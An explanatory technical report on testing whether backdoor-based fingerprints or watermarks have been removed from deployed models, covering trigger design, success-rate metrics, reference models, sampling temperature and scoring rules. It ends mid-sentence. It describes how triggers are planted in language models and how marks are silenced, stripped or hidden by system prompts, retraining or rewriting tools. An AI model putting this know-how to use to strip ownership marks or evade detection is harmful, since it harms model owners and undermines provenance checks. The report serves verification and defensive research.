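# Verifying the removal of fingerprints or watermarks from deployed models

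## Embedded triggers and what it means to remove them

Developers of machine-learning models sometimes train a secret behaviour into a model so that they can recognise copies of it later. The developer chooses a few unusual inputs and trains the model to return a specific output for each. If somebody takes the model, adapts it and offers it under a new name, the behaviour often remains, and the developer can check for it by sending those inputs to the suspect service. Research papers call this behaviour a watermark or a fingerprint, and this report uses *mark* for both. Each secret input is a *trigger*, and the output planted for it is its *target reply*. The *owner* planted the mark and holds the triggers. The *operator* runs the deployed model and answers queries, and may be the owner or someone else.

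A mark can also disappear because its owner removes it, ordinary retraining gradually erases it, or someone with a stolen copy strips it out. To check whether it is gone, a tester sends the triggers and looks for the target replies, then sends unrelated inputs to confirm that the model still works. The results are hard to interpret because a model can stop giving the target replies for reasons other than losing the mark.

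### How a trigger gets into a model

The use of triggers as a sign of ownership goes back to *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018). The weakness is the backdoor, a known security problem in which an attacker who controls part of a model's training can teach it to misbehave on inputs the attacker chooses. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the malicious version as a conditional instruction the model has learned, so that a certain phrase triggers a certain harmful act. Neural networks can be backdoored because they have far more parameters than their task requires, and the spare capacity can hold arbitrary exceptions. Adi and colleagues deliberately used that capacity to store harmless exceptions.

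In their formal definition, a backdoor is a set of trigger inputs T together with a function that assigns a wrong label to each of them. A model carries the backdoor if it mislabels at most a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs outside T and departs from the planted labels on at most the same fraction of inputs in T.

They took 100 abstract images unrelated to the classifier's task and gave each a random label, such as "automobile". During training, they added two of these images to every batch of ordinary photographs. They did this with both a new classifier and one that was already trained, on two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred).

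| Classifier | CIFAR-10, ordinary test images | CIFAR-10, triggers | CIFAR-100, ordinary test images | CIFAR-100, triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 93.42% | 7% | 74.01% | 1% |
| Mark trained in from the start | 93.81% | 100% | 73.67% | 100% |
| Mark added to a finished classifier | 93.65% | 100% | 73.62% | 100% |

The marked classifiers gave every planted label and lost almost no accuracy on ordinary photographs. The unmarked classifiers matched a few planted labels by chance, more often when there were fewer classes. The rate of these chance matches is the *null rate*, q. The *marked rate*, p, is the rate at which a model that still carries the mark gives target replies.

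Language models answer in free text, which makes a chance match much less likely. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) used ten triggers, each a scrambled string of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random entries from the model's vocabulary, followed by the word FINGERPRINT. All ten shared one target reply, ハリネズミ (Japanese for "hedgehog"). The researchers added fifty ordinary instructions with ordinary answers to keep the model's output from degrading into nonsense. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on the sixty examples took under a minute on a single graphics processor.

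Although the data set was small, the researchers had to take care to keep the rest of the model's behaviour intact. When they updated all the parameters on the scrambled strings, scores on standard benchmarks fell. They got better results by placing each string in a natural-looking dialogue and training the model only on the reply, not on the string. Even then, although ordinary inputs never produced the target reply, inputs resembling a trigger produced it 35.7% of the time in one 13-billion-parameter model that had gone through further training.

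The paper scores a mark by its *fingerprint success rate* (FSR), the share of triggers that draw the target reply. For triggers x₁ to xₙ and a model M with target reply y:

FSR = (number of triggers xᵢ for which M(xᵢ) = y) / n

A freshly marked model should have an FSR of 100%. Lower values are common after a downstream user has fine-tuned the model, that is, trained it further on new data. With full-parameter training on the plain scrambled strings, average FSR after fine-tuning was between 32% and 44% on ten of the study's eleven models. A mark with an FSR in that range has been weakened but not removed.

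Later designs differ in what sets off the reply. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, distinguish triggers that a model memorises whole from triggers that follow a rule. The hedgehog strings are memorised triggers; each appeared in the training data, and the owner can list them all. A rule-based trigger is any input that meets a condition, such as a prompt containing certain tokens or a conversation whose second turn contradicts the first. A tester can try every memorised trigger but only a sample of the inputs that satisfy a rule.

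### Fingerprints, watermarks and their namesakes

Adi and colleagues called their planted behaviour a watermark. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* plants similar behaviour but calls it a fingerprint, and states in a footnote that other researchers have "abused" the term "watermark". Xu and colleagues try to reconcile the two terms with the label "backdoor watermark as fingerprint". The label is clumsy but accurate, because most of what language-model papers call black-box fingerprints, which an owner can check using only inputs and outputs, are watermarks made from backdoors.

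"Fingerprint" and "watermark" also have other meanings, for which a trigger test is of little use. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, reserved "fingerprint" for features that nobody planted in the model. Xu and colleagues call these intrinsic fingerprints and include statistical regularities in the weights, stylistic patterns and characteristic mistakes. One kind is easy to confuse with a planted mark. In a method called TRAP, the owner searches for a string of characters that makes a finished model give a chosen answer. From the outside, this looks just like a trigger and a target reply. But no training put the association there, so if the string stops working, the tester learns only that the model changed, not whether a mark was removed.

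Text watermarks put a statistical signal into the sentences a model generates, so that a reader with the right detector can recognise the text as machine-written or trace where it came from. The detector examines the text itself and doesn't need a secret question.

Some owners write an identifying string of bits into a model's weights. Reading it normally requires *white-box* access, meaning access to the weights, whereas *black-box* access covers only inputs and outputs. Owners can remove some marks of this type exactly. *Reversible Quantization Index Modulation for Static Deep Neural Network Watermarking* (2023) describes a scheme in which the owner extracts the mark and recovers the original weights perfectly. Triggers that a model learned in training can't be undone this way, which is a large part of why their removal needs testing.

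Most existing black-box fingerprints still rely on private pairs of queries and responses, according to *The Shape of Ownership* (2026). *ForgetMark* (2026) tries to avoid fixed pairs but still reports an FSR, alongside average accuracy on 18 ordinary tasks. *The Shape of Ownership* instead proposes a mark spread across the way a model organises its answers in a subject area, which the owner detects by pooling evidence from many natural questions. Because such a mark doesn't depend on any single reply, testing for its removal would mean comparing distributions.

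### Who needs to know that a mark is gone

An owner might want to retire a mark whose triggers have leaked. Triggers are almost certain to leak if the owner uses the mark in a dispute, because the simplest way to prove ownership is to show them. Adi and colleagues point out that anyone who has seen the triggers can then retrain the model on them to remove the mark, so an owner who proves ownership this way can rely on the mark only once. They proposed cryptographic protocols to avoid this problem.

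*Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) considers a related problem, in which the buyer of a model fears that the seller will later use a hidden mark to reclaim it. The paper sets a strict standard by requiring a procedure that always distinguishes a clean model from a marked one without being given the triggers, since a dishonest seller would withhold them. A trigger test cannot meet that standard because it can show only that the model no longer responds to a particular known trigger. It therefore helps a buyer only to the extent that the seller has disclosed every mark.

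Both situations appear to be hypothetical so far. The nearest public event is a leak in January 2024, when a model named "miqu-1-70b" appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an old Mistral model and described the copy as "watermarked". Mensch did not say what kind of watermark it was, and there is no sign that Mistral later retired the watermark or checked whether it had been removed.

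Owners sometimes need to check whether a service is running a copy of their model. Xu and colleagues describe one case of copying, in which the team behind Llama3-V, a 2024 model, withdrew it after admitting that it derived from another group's work without attribution. If an owner queries a suspect service and the triggers don't produce the expected replies, the service may be running an unrelated model, a copy that has lost its mark, or a copy whose operator is hiding the replies. The owner usually has only black-box access, and so has to tell these possibilities apart without inspecting the model.

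Researchers who study removal methods work under far easier conditions than an owner who queries a deployed service and doesn't get the expected response to the triggers. The researchers planted the mark themselves, hold the weights, and can keep an unmarked version for comparison. Nearly all published evidence on removal comes from this setting, and some of it does not transfer to the owner's. People who planted triggers in their own data can also use the same tests to check that a company has deleted that data's influence from its model.

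### The two-sided test

A *two-sided test* combines a trigger test with a retained-function test, and a mark counts as removed only if the model passes both. To pass the trigger test, the model's FSR must fall to the null rate, which is well above zero for an image classifier with few classes. *Retained function* is the model's performance on inputs unrelated to the mark. To pass the retained-function test, this performance must stay within a stated margin of that of a reference model the tester has specified.

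Adi and colleagues combined these two conditions in 2018, but from the defender's side, as a game that no adversary should be able to win against a good mark. The adversary receives the marked model and returns an altered one. The adversary wins if the altered model is about as accurate as the original and the owner's verification procedure no longer finds the mark. Without the accuracy condition, an adversary could win by setting every weight to zero, which removes the mark but also destroys the model.

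Real removal attempts can do milder damage of the same kind. *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a removal method on a 7-billion-parameter chat model that carried an instructional fingerprint. The first stage reduced FSR from 100% to 0%, which on its own would suggest complete success, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 4.26 to 25.2. A second stage of training brought perplexity down to 9.10, still more than double the starting value. Whether that model passes depends on the margin the tester has set, and a tester who checked only the triggers would miss the damage.

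The opposite mistake is to take good performance as evidence that the mark is gone. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the classifier trained with the mark from the start scored slightly higher on ordinary photographs than the unmarked one. An owner who ran only the usual benchmarks would wrongly conclude that a fully marked model had no mark. Designers of marks aim to preserve performance, since a mark that damaged the product would be of no use to its owner.

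The verification threshold from the 2018 game should not carry over into a removal test. The procedure there reports a mark only if all but a fraction ε of the triggers give their planted labels. With 100 triggers and an ε of 5%, a classifier that still gave 80 of the planted labels would count as unmarked, although a CIFAR-10 classifier that had never seen the triggers gave only seven. So strict a threshold makes sense for an accusation of theft, where a false alarm harms an innocent party, but it is much too lenient as evidence of removal. Over a wide range of FSR values, the owner can no longer prove the mark even though it is far from gone.

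### Erased or only silenced

Even a model that passes both sides may still contain the mark. A mark is *silenced* if the target replies no longer appear but the mark is still in the weights. It is *erased* if it is no longer in the weights and does not return under further ordinary training.

Xu and colleagues divide removal methods into those that retrain the model and those that interfere with its prompts or outputs while it runs. The second kind leaves the weights unchanged, so it silences the mark at best, and anyone who obtains the bare weights can query the mark again. Retraining may erase a mark, but it is not guaranteed to. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) saw weakened marks come back after training on clean data with no triggers.

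A marked model can also stop giving the planted answer without anyone intending it. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), researchers adapted a marked image classifier to a new task with new labels. The target label was not among them, so the adapted classifier could not give the planted answer, and a trigger test would have found nothing. The mark was still there, and the researchers could recover and verify it. Fu and Li (2023) designed *OVLA* so that the triggers work only after the owner applies a secret change to the weights. Without that change, a black-box trigger test would return the same result before and after removal.

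## Preparing the triggers, the reference models and the access

When a trigger does not produce the target reply, the tester has to know whether it would have done so before the removal, on the same service with the same settings. The tester should collect that information before sending the first query, because some of it is permanently lost once the owner alters or deletes the marked model.

### The trigger list

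The tester needs the exact text of every trigger, its target reply and the format in which the model learned it. The format matters because many language-model marks began as plain text for a model to continue, while most deployed models expect a conversation. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) had to adapt two earlier kinds of mark to the chat format before comparing them with their own in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*.

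The trigger list also has to match the copy being tested. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) considers an owner who shares a model with many companies and plants a different random selection of triggers in each copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the company that received it. In the paper's simulation of 2,048 copies, each trigger had a 24.3% chance of being planted in a given copy. A tester who used the master list would get no fingerprint response to about three-quarters of the triggers, even if the copy's fingerprint was fully intact.

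Before the removal, the owner should record how the marked model responds to each trigger and under what settings. If a trigger never worked reliably, its failure after the removal is not evidence that the mark was removed.

Some of the triggers should be kept in reserve, neither used nor disclosed. Nasery and colleagues advise owners to assume, in the worst case, that a trigger becomes public the first time they test it and is useless from then on, because an operator could block it. A reserve also helps show how far a removal reached. If the used triggers no longer produce their target replies but the reserved ones still do, the removal affected only the triggers that somebody had seen. A reserve is less informative for a mark like the hedgehog fingerprint, whose triggers all share one target reply, because anything that suppresses that reply disables all the triggers at once.

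### How many triggers a model can hold

A verifier with only ten triggers can hold few back. According to Nasery and colleagues, earlier schemes planted at most about 100 triggers. Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 in Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open eight-billion-parameter model, without significantly lowering its benchmark scores.

Earlier schemes had problems because of how they paired triggers with replies. Scrambled strings do little harm to the model, but an operator can easily spot and block them. Ordinary English sentences blend in with real queries, but when the researchers gave each sentence a random reply, the model's scores fell sharply beyond 256 triggers. The researchers suggest this happened because a random reply to a natural sentence is so improbable that the model has to change a great deal to learn it.

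Their solution is to choose replies that are unusual but sensible. For each trigger, the unmarked model ranks every possible next token (a word or part of a word) by probability. The method skips the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 80%, then picks at random from the next three. For example, a marked model might answer "Deutsch" instead of "German" when asked for the official language of Germany.

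Each trigger is less durable when the model holds more of them. After ordinary fine-tuning, 77% of triggers still worked in a model that held 1,024, and a little over 60% in one that held 8,192, although the number still working rose from roughly 790 to more than 4,900. Nasery and colleagues limit how far the model may drift from its original behaviour while it learns the mark, so adding triggers makes the average target reply less probable and easier to forget. A tester with a long list can therefore expect some triggers to stop working after any retraining, whether or not anyone tried to remove them.

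### Three reference models

To check that the test works, the tester sends the triggers to the marked model as it was before the removal, using the same software and settings as for the model under test. If the marked model gives few target replies, their absence from the model under test is not evidence that the mark was removed. An owner who plans to retire a mark should therefore keep a copy of the marked weights. Old records of the marked model's replies are a weaker substitute, since they can't show how it would behave under a system prompt written later.

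A model that never carried the mark shows how often target replies appear by chance. The best choice is the same model from just before the owner planted the mark, because this rate depends on the model and on how the owner chose the replies. In the scheme of Nasery and colleagues, the average target reply had a probability of 0.014 before marking. If the service samples tokens according to their probabilities, an unmarked model would match about 14 of 1,024 single-token replies. If it always picks the most probable token, the unmarked model should match none, because the method never chooses the top-ranked token as a target reply. A model from another family may rank the same replies differently.

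A marked model that has had ordinary further training shows how much of the mark would have faded anyway. Without this comparison, a tester may credit a removal method with an effect that any retraining would have had. Nasery and colleagues trained marked copies of Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers unrelated to the triggers. In copies with 1,024 triggers and the same safeguards for general performance, 77% of the unusual-but-sensible replies survived, but only 8.9% of the random replies to English sentences did. A removal method that reduced the random-reply mark to 9% would therefore have done no more than ordinary training.

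Published survival figures are a poor replacement for this reference model. Gloaguen and colleagues also planted 1,024 triggers with unusual-but-sensible replies in a version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on Alpaca, and fewer than 40% survived. They used the chat version of the model and required an exact match with a long reply, whereas Nasery and colleagues used the base version and checked a single token. Gloaguen and colleagues also trained for three passes through the data instead of two, at twice the learning rate. Any of these differences might explain the gap between the two results. The further-trained reference should therefore start from the same marked model and receive about as much training as the removal involved, on data unrelated to the mark.

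### Reproducing the deployed configuration

The way an operator deploys a model can affect a trigger, even when the operator doesn't know that the model carries a mark. The operator usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions given to the model before each user's message, and sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. To save money, the operator may also quantize the model (store its weights at lower precision) or prune it (set the less important weights to zero).

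Gloaguen and colleagues measured these effects on three small chat models (Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B) in what they count as 25 common deployment scenarios. They compared their own mark with two older kinds. One uses eight scrambled strings that share a single reply, and the other uses 1,024 English prompts, each with its own reply. Their FSR score is the share of five detection runs that found the mark, not the share of triggers that drew the target reply. The table gives the number of successful runs out of five for the older marks, in the order 1B / 3B / 8B.

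| Deployed model | Scrambled strings (8 triggers) | English prompts (1,024 triggers) |
|---|---|---|
| Never marked | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Temperature 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 | 5 / 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 / 5 |
| System prompt: acknowledge the question first | 5 / 5 / 5 | 5 / 0 / 0 |
| System prompt: advertise the service's name first | 0 / 1 / 5 | 2 / 0 / 0 |
| Quantized to 8 bits | 5 / 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 / 5 |
| Quantized to 4 bits | 5 / 5 / 5 | 5 / 0 / 1 |
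| 20% of weights pruned (Wanda method) | 5 / 0 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 50% of weights pruned (either method tested) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| All weights fine-tuned on Alpaca | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| All weights fine-tuned on Dolly, a similar data set | 1 / 1 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

A system prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can only hide a mark, and its effects are hard to predict. In the 8B model, the 1,024-trigger mark went undetected under a prompt to acknowledge each question, but was detected in all five runs under a prompt to answer only questions about the weather. The tester has to use the actual system prompt, since a similar one may give a different result. Quantization, pruning and fine-tuning do change the weights, so they may have partly or wholly erased the mark, but it's impossible to tell which from the table.

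The table can show a zero even when some triggers still work. For the 1,024-trigger mark, a run counted as a detection only if at least 401 replies matched, so 400 matching replies would still have produced a zero. The same cut-off may hide a decline at higher temperatures. Nasery and colleagues did see fewer target replies as they raised the temperature, although the model's performance on ordinary tasks fell faster. A removal test therefore needs the individual replies, whatever scoring rule the tester applies.

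The mark that Gloaguen and colleagues designed themselves was detectable in all five runs in every scenario, on all three models. It has no fixed list of triggers. The owner chooses a broad subject area, in this case anything written in French, and trains the model to leave a statistical pattern in its replies there. A secret key and the preceding token together divide the vocabulary into a "green" quarter and a "red" three-quarters, and the model learns to favour green tokens. To look for the mark, the owner sends French questions, joins the replies together and calculates

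z = (g − 0.25) / (β √(0.25 × 0.75 / n))

where g is the green share of the tokens, n is the number of tokens counted and β is a correction to the variance. For an unmarked model, z stays close to zero. The researchers report a mark when z is so high that an unmarked model would reach it only once in a thousand tests, which is about 3.1.

For a mark of this kind, the tester needs the key and the subject area, and must plan to collect enough text. Suppose that retraining has weakened the mark until only 27% of the tokens are green. Leaving β aside, a single reply of 200 tokens gives a z of about 0.65, which is too low to distinguish the text from unmarked text. The score passes 3.1 only after about 4,500 tokens, or 23 such replies. With 1,000 questions, which they estimated cost roughly $0.20, Gloaguen and colleagues still found the mark after further training on French conversations had weakened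 the pattern in each reply.

A tester's access determines how much of the configuration they can reproduce. An owner who is retiring a mark from its own service can run all three reference models with the service's real system prompt, precision and temperature. The owner can also query the bare weights, and if the target replies return there, the deployment had only suppressed them. Someone testing another company's service can't do either, and usually doesn't know the system prompt. Even if the operator isn't interfering, the absence of target replies from such a service is weak evidence that the mark is gone.

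### Why removal can't be shown without the key

All of this preparation depends on the owner's secrets. A person without the triggers can send a model thousands of questions and see nothing unusual, even if the mark is intact. Someone who removes a mark without knowing the triggers therefore cannot show that it is gone.

In a public example, Anthropic began watermarking the output of its Claude models on 2 August 2026 to comply with European Union rules, although this was a watermark on text, not a secret reply planted in a model. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several words would do equally well, a secret key and the few preceding words determine which one the model uses. Readers can't see the resulting pattern, but anyone with the key can check whether a passage fits it.

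Tools that promised to strip the watermark appeared within days. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported on 13 August that their claims were unverified, because Anthropic had not released its detection method. Many of the tools concentrated on deleting metadata and hidden characters, which could not have affected this watermark, since Anthropic says it adds no hidden characters to the text. The most popular tool, by the Paris entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer, also rewrites the text, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (2026). By 19 August it had more than 14,000 stars on GitHub, but it came with no guarantee that the watermark was gone. Rewriting is at least a plausible approach, because Anthropic accepts that replacing every word removes the watermark, though it expects light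 editing to leave some of it behind. The tool's users had no way to tell how much of the watermark remained in their text.

A detector has appeared since then, but most people can't use it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text detection was in private preview as of early December 2026, open to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media and independent researchers, and to selected businesses that have to check their own Claude output. Anthropic also offers a public checker, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, but it reads only the signed labels attached to files and does not examine text. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) found in November that most people could not test for the watermark, and that AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys.

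A researcher with access could now test the removal tools, but would first have to confirm that the detector finds the watermark in the original text. Anthropic warns that several older Claude models may not reliably produce the watermark when a user changes the temperature or two related sampling settings. Very short passages may also contain too few word choices for a reliable signal. Without this check, a tool that changed nothing would appear to have worked on a text whose watermark was never detectable.

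## Querying the triggers and scoring the replies

Scoring is easy when a model answers a trigger with exactly the planted words. It is harder when the model adds a greeting before them, paraphrases them, or produces them in three replies out of ten. The tester may then raise a *false alarm*, concluding that the mark is still there when it is gone, or make a *miss*, concluding that it is gone when it is still there. Most choices that make one of these errors rarer make the other more common.

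### Sending the triggers

The tester should write down the settings and the scoring rule before sending anything, because someone who picks the rule after reading the replies can often find one that gives the result they wanted. The queries then go in this order:

1. Send every trigger to the marked reference model, to confirm that the trigger still works.
2. Send the same triggers, with the same settings, to the never-marked and further-trained reference models.
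3. Send them to the model under test, each in a new conversation, so that earlier messages can't affect the reply.
4. For each trigger, ask for one reply at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, and then for several replies at the service's usual temperature.
5. Save every reply in full, together with refusals, error messages and any token probabilities.
6. Score the replies from all the models by the same rule, preferably without knowing which model wrote which.

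Small changes to a trigger can sharply reduce how often a model gives the target reply. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *From Construction to Injection*, used three existing methods to plant marks with English phrases as triggers, then added the phrases to the end of other sentences. The models gave the target reply 59% to 68% of the time, but 5% to 6% when the phrases were in lower case. A tester who retypes a trigger, or lets software tidy it up, could therefore lose most of the response even though nobody has removed the mark.

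The question that contains the trigger can also affect the FSR. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Driven Injection*, built triggers that mix words from several languages. Average FSR was 100% when they put the triggers in questions written with a cultural theme, and 97.9% when they used plain questions.

For their main measurements, Cui and colleagues generated 50 replies per trigger at a temperature of 0.1 and cut each reply off at 20 tokens. Those settings suit an owner who wants to show that a new mark works, but a removal test that uses them can easily miss a surviving mark. A polite opening sentence can use up all 20 tokens before the target reply begins, and a temperature of 0.1 can keep the target from appearing even when it is still quite probable.

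### The fingerprint success rate

The simplest FSR formula assumes one target reply and one query per trigger. A more general version allows for several accepted replies and repeated queries. Suppose there are n triggers, the tester collects m replies to each, and Yᵢ is the set of replies that the owner accepts for trigger i. If rᵢⱼ is the model's j-th reply to that trigger, then

FSR = (number of replies rᵢⱼ that match a member of Yᵢ) / (n × m)

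With 100 triggers and ten replies to each, 300 matching replies give an FSR of 30%. This could mean that 30 triggers work every time and 70 never do, or that all 100 work about three times in ten. The removal has left 30 triggers untouched in the first case, and has weakened all of them but eliminated none in the second. The tester should report the number of matches for each trigger along with the overall FSR.

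### When a reply counts as the target

Researchers have not agreed on how to compare a reply with its target. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes rules ranging from strict to lenient. The strictest requires the reply to begin with the target, ignoring differences in spacing. A looser rule accepts the target anywhere in the reply, and an even looser one accepts a keyword from it. A tester using a strict rule will rarely mistake an unmarked model for a marked one, but a lenient rule can still detect the mark after the reply has been altered. An even more lenient option is to accept any reply that means the same as the target.

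The table applies these rules to invented replies. The target is the one Gloaguen and colleagues used for their chat version of the hedgehog mark, and the keyword is the Japanese word.

| Reply | Begins with target | Contains target | Contains keyword | Means the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on my fingerprint, the message is: ハリネズミ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Welcome to our service! Based on my fingerprint, the message is: ハリネズミ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
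| The hidden word is ハリネズミ. | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The secret message is "hedgehog". | No | No | No | Yes |
| I can't decipher this text. | No | No | No | No |

If a model answered every trigger in the second form, a tester using the strictest rule would record an FSR of 0% and report that the mark was gone, while one who searched the whole reply would record 100%. A similar effect may explain why Gloaguen and colleagues, who counted exact matches, no longer detected the hedgehog mark in their smallest model when a system prompt told the model to advertise the service's name first.

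Lenient scoring rules produce false positives when the target is close to a normal answer. If the target is "Deutsch", an unmarked model asked for Germany's official language might reply "German (Deutsch)", which contains the target. If the tester accepts any reply with the same meaning, even a plain "German" counts, and an unmarked model gets an FSR close to 100%. Matching by meaning works only when an unmarked model would have no reason to express the target's meaning, as when the trigger is a scrambled string and the target means "hedgehog".

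*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) argues against exact matching because a language model samples its words, so the same input can produce different replies. An exact-match rate therefore depends on the sampling settings and can make a mark look weaker than it is. The paper instead proposes collecting replies with and without the trigger and testing whether the two distributions differ significantly. This can detect a mark whose exact wording has changed. However, a scrambled string will draw unusual replies from almost any model, marked or not. For a removal test, the inputs without the trigger should therefore look like triggers, for example new scrambled strings that the owner never planted.

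### Deterministic and sampled replies

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of decoding matters. Suppose the target reply is a single token. The marked model gives it a probability of 0.99, the treated model 0.30 and a never-marked model 0.000001. The treated model gives the remaining 0.70 to one other token.

| | Marked | Treated | Never marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.000001 |
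| FSR at temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected FSR at temperature 1 | 99% | 30% | 0.0001% |
| Chance of at least one target in ten replies at temperature 1 | Almost 100% | 97% | 0.001% |

At temperature 0, the treated model always picks the other token, so it looks the same as the model that never carried the mark. At temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the tester has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of seeing the target at least once in ten replies.

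Sampling at a low temperature doesn't solve the problem. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.1, odds of 0.30 to 0.70 become 0.30¹⁰ to 0.70¹⁰, so the target's probability drops from 0.30 to about 0.0002. The chance that the target appears in any of 50 replies is then only about 1%.

Researchers have seen the same effect in machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular information. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked models for the new number of a Polish bus route, which came from a news article the models were supposed to have forgotten. At temperature 0, a model treated with one unlearning method replied, "The BBC is not responsible for the content of external sites." When the researchers drew 64 replies at a temperature of 0.2, at least one gave the correct number,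 669. Two other methods also failed this way. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) cites earlier work in which ordinary sampling recovered information that most unlearned models no longer gave at temperature 0.

Reisizadeh and colleagues offer the explanation that unlearning may stop a sensitive token from being the most probable first choice but leave it some probability. If sampling happens to pick that token, the model assigns very high probability to the tokens that follow and produces the rest of the answer. A long target reply could return the same way once the model has produced its first word.

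The bus example also shows how false alarms can arise. A model retrained without the article still gave 669 in at least one of its 64 replies. The question mentioned the old route number, 666, so guessing 669 by chance was not especially unlikely. If the tester counts a single appearance as proof that the mark remains, more sampling will eventually produce a false positive on a clean model. The tester should therefore query the never-marked model the same number of times and compare how often the target appears in each model's replies.

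When the tester has collected more replies than the number of interest, Reisizadeh and colleagues have a formula that uses all of them. If c of n replies match, the estimated chance of at least one match in k replies is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five matches in 50 replies, the estimate for ten replies is 69%. A single batch of ten would have given only a yes or a no. For replies that match to a degree, the researchers replace the yes-or-no count with a score between 0 and 1 and estimate the highest score among k replies. The score can come from ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, from a comparison of meaning, or from another language model acting as a judge.

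### Scoring by the probability of the target

Some operators return token probabilities with each reply, and a tester who has the weights can compute them directly. In either case, the tester can measure how likely the target was instead of waiting for it to appear. In the invented case, a single query would show a target probability of 0.30, which is 300,000 times the probability in the never-marked model.

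Differences of this size are easier to judge on a logarithmic scale. The base-10 logarithms of the three probabilities are about −0.004 for the marked model, −0.52 for the treated model and −6 for the never-marked model. The treatment cut the probability by more than two-thirds, but on this scale it moved the model only about 9% of the way to the never-marked one.

To score a reply of several tokens, the tester multiplies together the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the trigger and the earlier tokens of the reply. Long replies have low probabilities even in a marked model. For example, a reply of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total probability of about 0.12. The tester should therefore compare the probability of the same reply across the reference models rather than apply one cut-off to every target reply.

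A deployed service may show probabilities only for the tokens it generated and a few alternatives. If the target's first token isn't on the list, the tester knows only that it was less likely than the tokens shown. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a method for services that give no probabilities. The verifier sends each prompt many times, records the first token of every reply, and uses the observed frequencies in place of probabilities. The paper warns that unrelated models can agree on some prompts by coincidence because they share training data or have similar designs. This is another reason to use the same model, before it was marked, as the reference.

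Probability scores can also miss a target that the model still produces. If the system prompt makes the model open with a greeting, the target's first token will have a very low probability at the start of the reply, even though the model may go on to give the target in full. The tester therefore needs to read the generated text as well.

### What absence looks like for each kind of mark

If a mark with one fixed reply per trigger has been removed, that reply should appear no more often than in the never-marked model. Other marks leave different evidence, and for some of them a missing reply is a sign that the mark is still there.

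When a trigger has several accepted replies, the mark is absent only if every one of them has fallen to its null rate. Li and colleagues planted five acceptable targets for each trigger and counted a reply as a success if it began with any of them. After they quantized a marked Llama model to 4 bits, one trigger's fourth target fell from nearly 40% of that trigger's successes to none, while the second target's share rose to more than 40%. Someone who checked only the fourth target would have reported that the trigger had stopped working, but FSR across all the triggers had fallen only from 100% to 98.6%.

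The French-language mark of Gloaguen and colleagues is a statistical signal across many replies, so the tester has no target reply to look for. If the mark has been removed, the share of green tokens in the combined replies should match the 25% expected of unmarked text. A weakened signal may show only in a longer sample, so the tester should analyse at least as much text as it took to find the mark in the further-trained reference model. The tester should also keep replies in the wrong language. When a system prompt told the models to answer only in English, they answered most French questions in English, but these replies still carried a weaker signal.

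To mark a model with *ForgetMark*, the owner picks questions that the original model answers confidently and trains it to stop giving those answers. The mark is this gap in the model's knowledge, so removing it brings the answers back. In one 7-billion-parameter model, marking reduced the average probability of the stored answers from 0.66 to around 10⁻¹⁷.

FSR for this mark is the share of questions whose stored answer is still missing. The paper counts an answer as missing if its probability, or its ROUGE-L overlap with the model's reply, is below 0.001. The researchers chose these thresholds using other models so that unmarked ones would almost never count as marked. Training a marked Mistral model for another 20,000 steps on ordinary conversations brought back many of the answers, and FSR dropped from 100% to 23% by probability and 18% by overlap.

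Thresholds this low are poorly suited to showing removal, because an answer that has recovered to a probability of 0.002 no longer counts as missing, even if the original model gave it 0.66. The tester should check whether the probabilities have returned to the original model's levels. Another model is not a reliable baseline, since an unrelated 8-billion-parameter model gave the same answers an average probability of only 0.38.

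*VertMark* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) marks models for medicine, finance and law by making a rare token behave like a common word from the field. To check for the mark, the owner sends a sentence containing the common word, then the same sentence with the rare token in its place. A marked model should respond to both alike. If the mark has been removed, the swap should change the output as much as it would in an unmarked model.

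For classifiers, the owner also sends a third version with a control token that resembles the trigger but has no part in the mark. For the trigger "Lodging", for example, the control is "Residence". The score is
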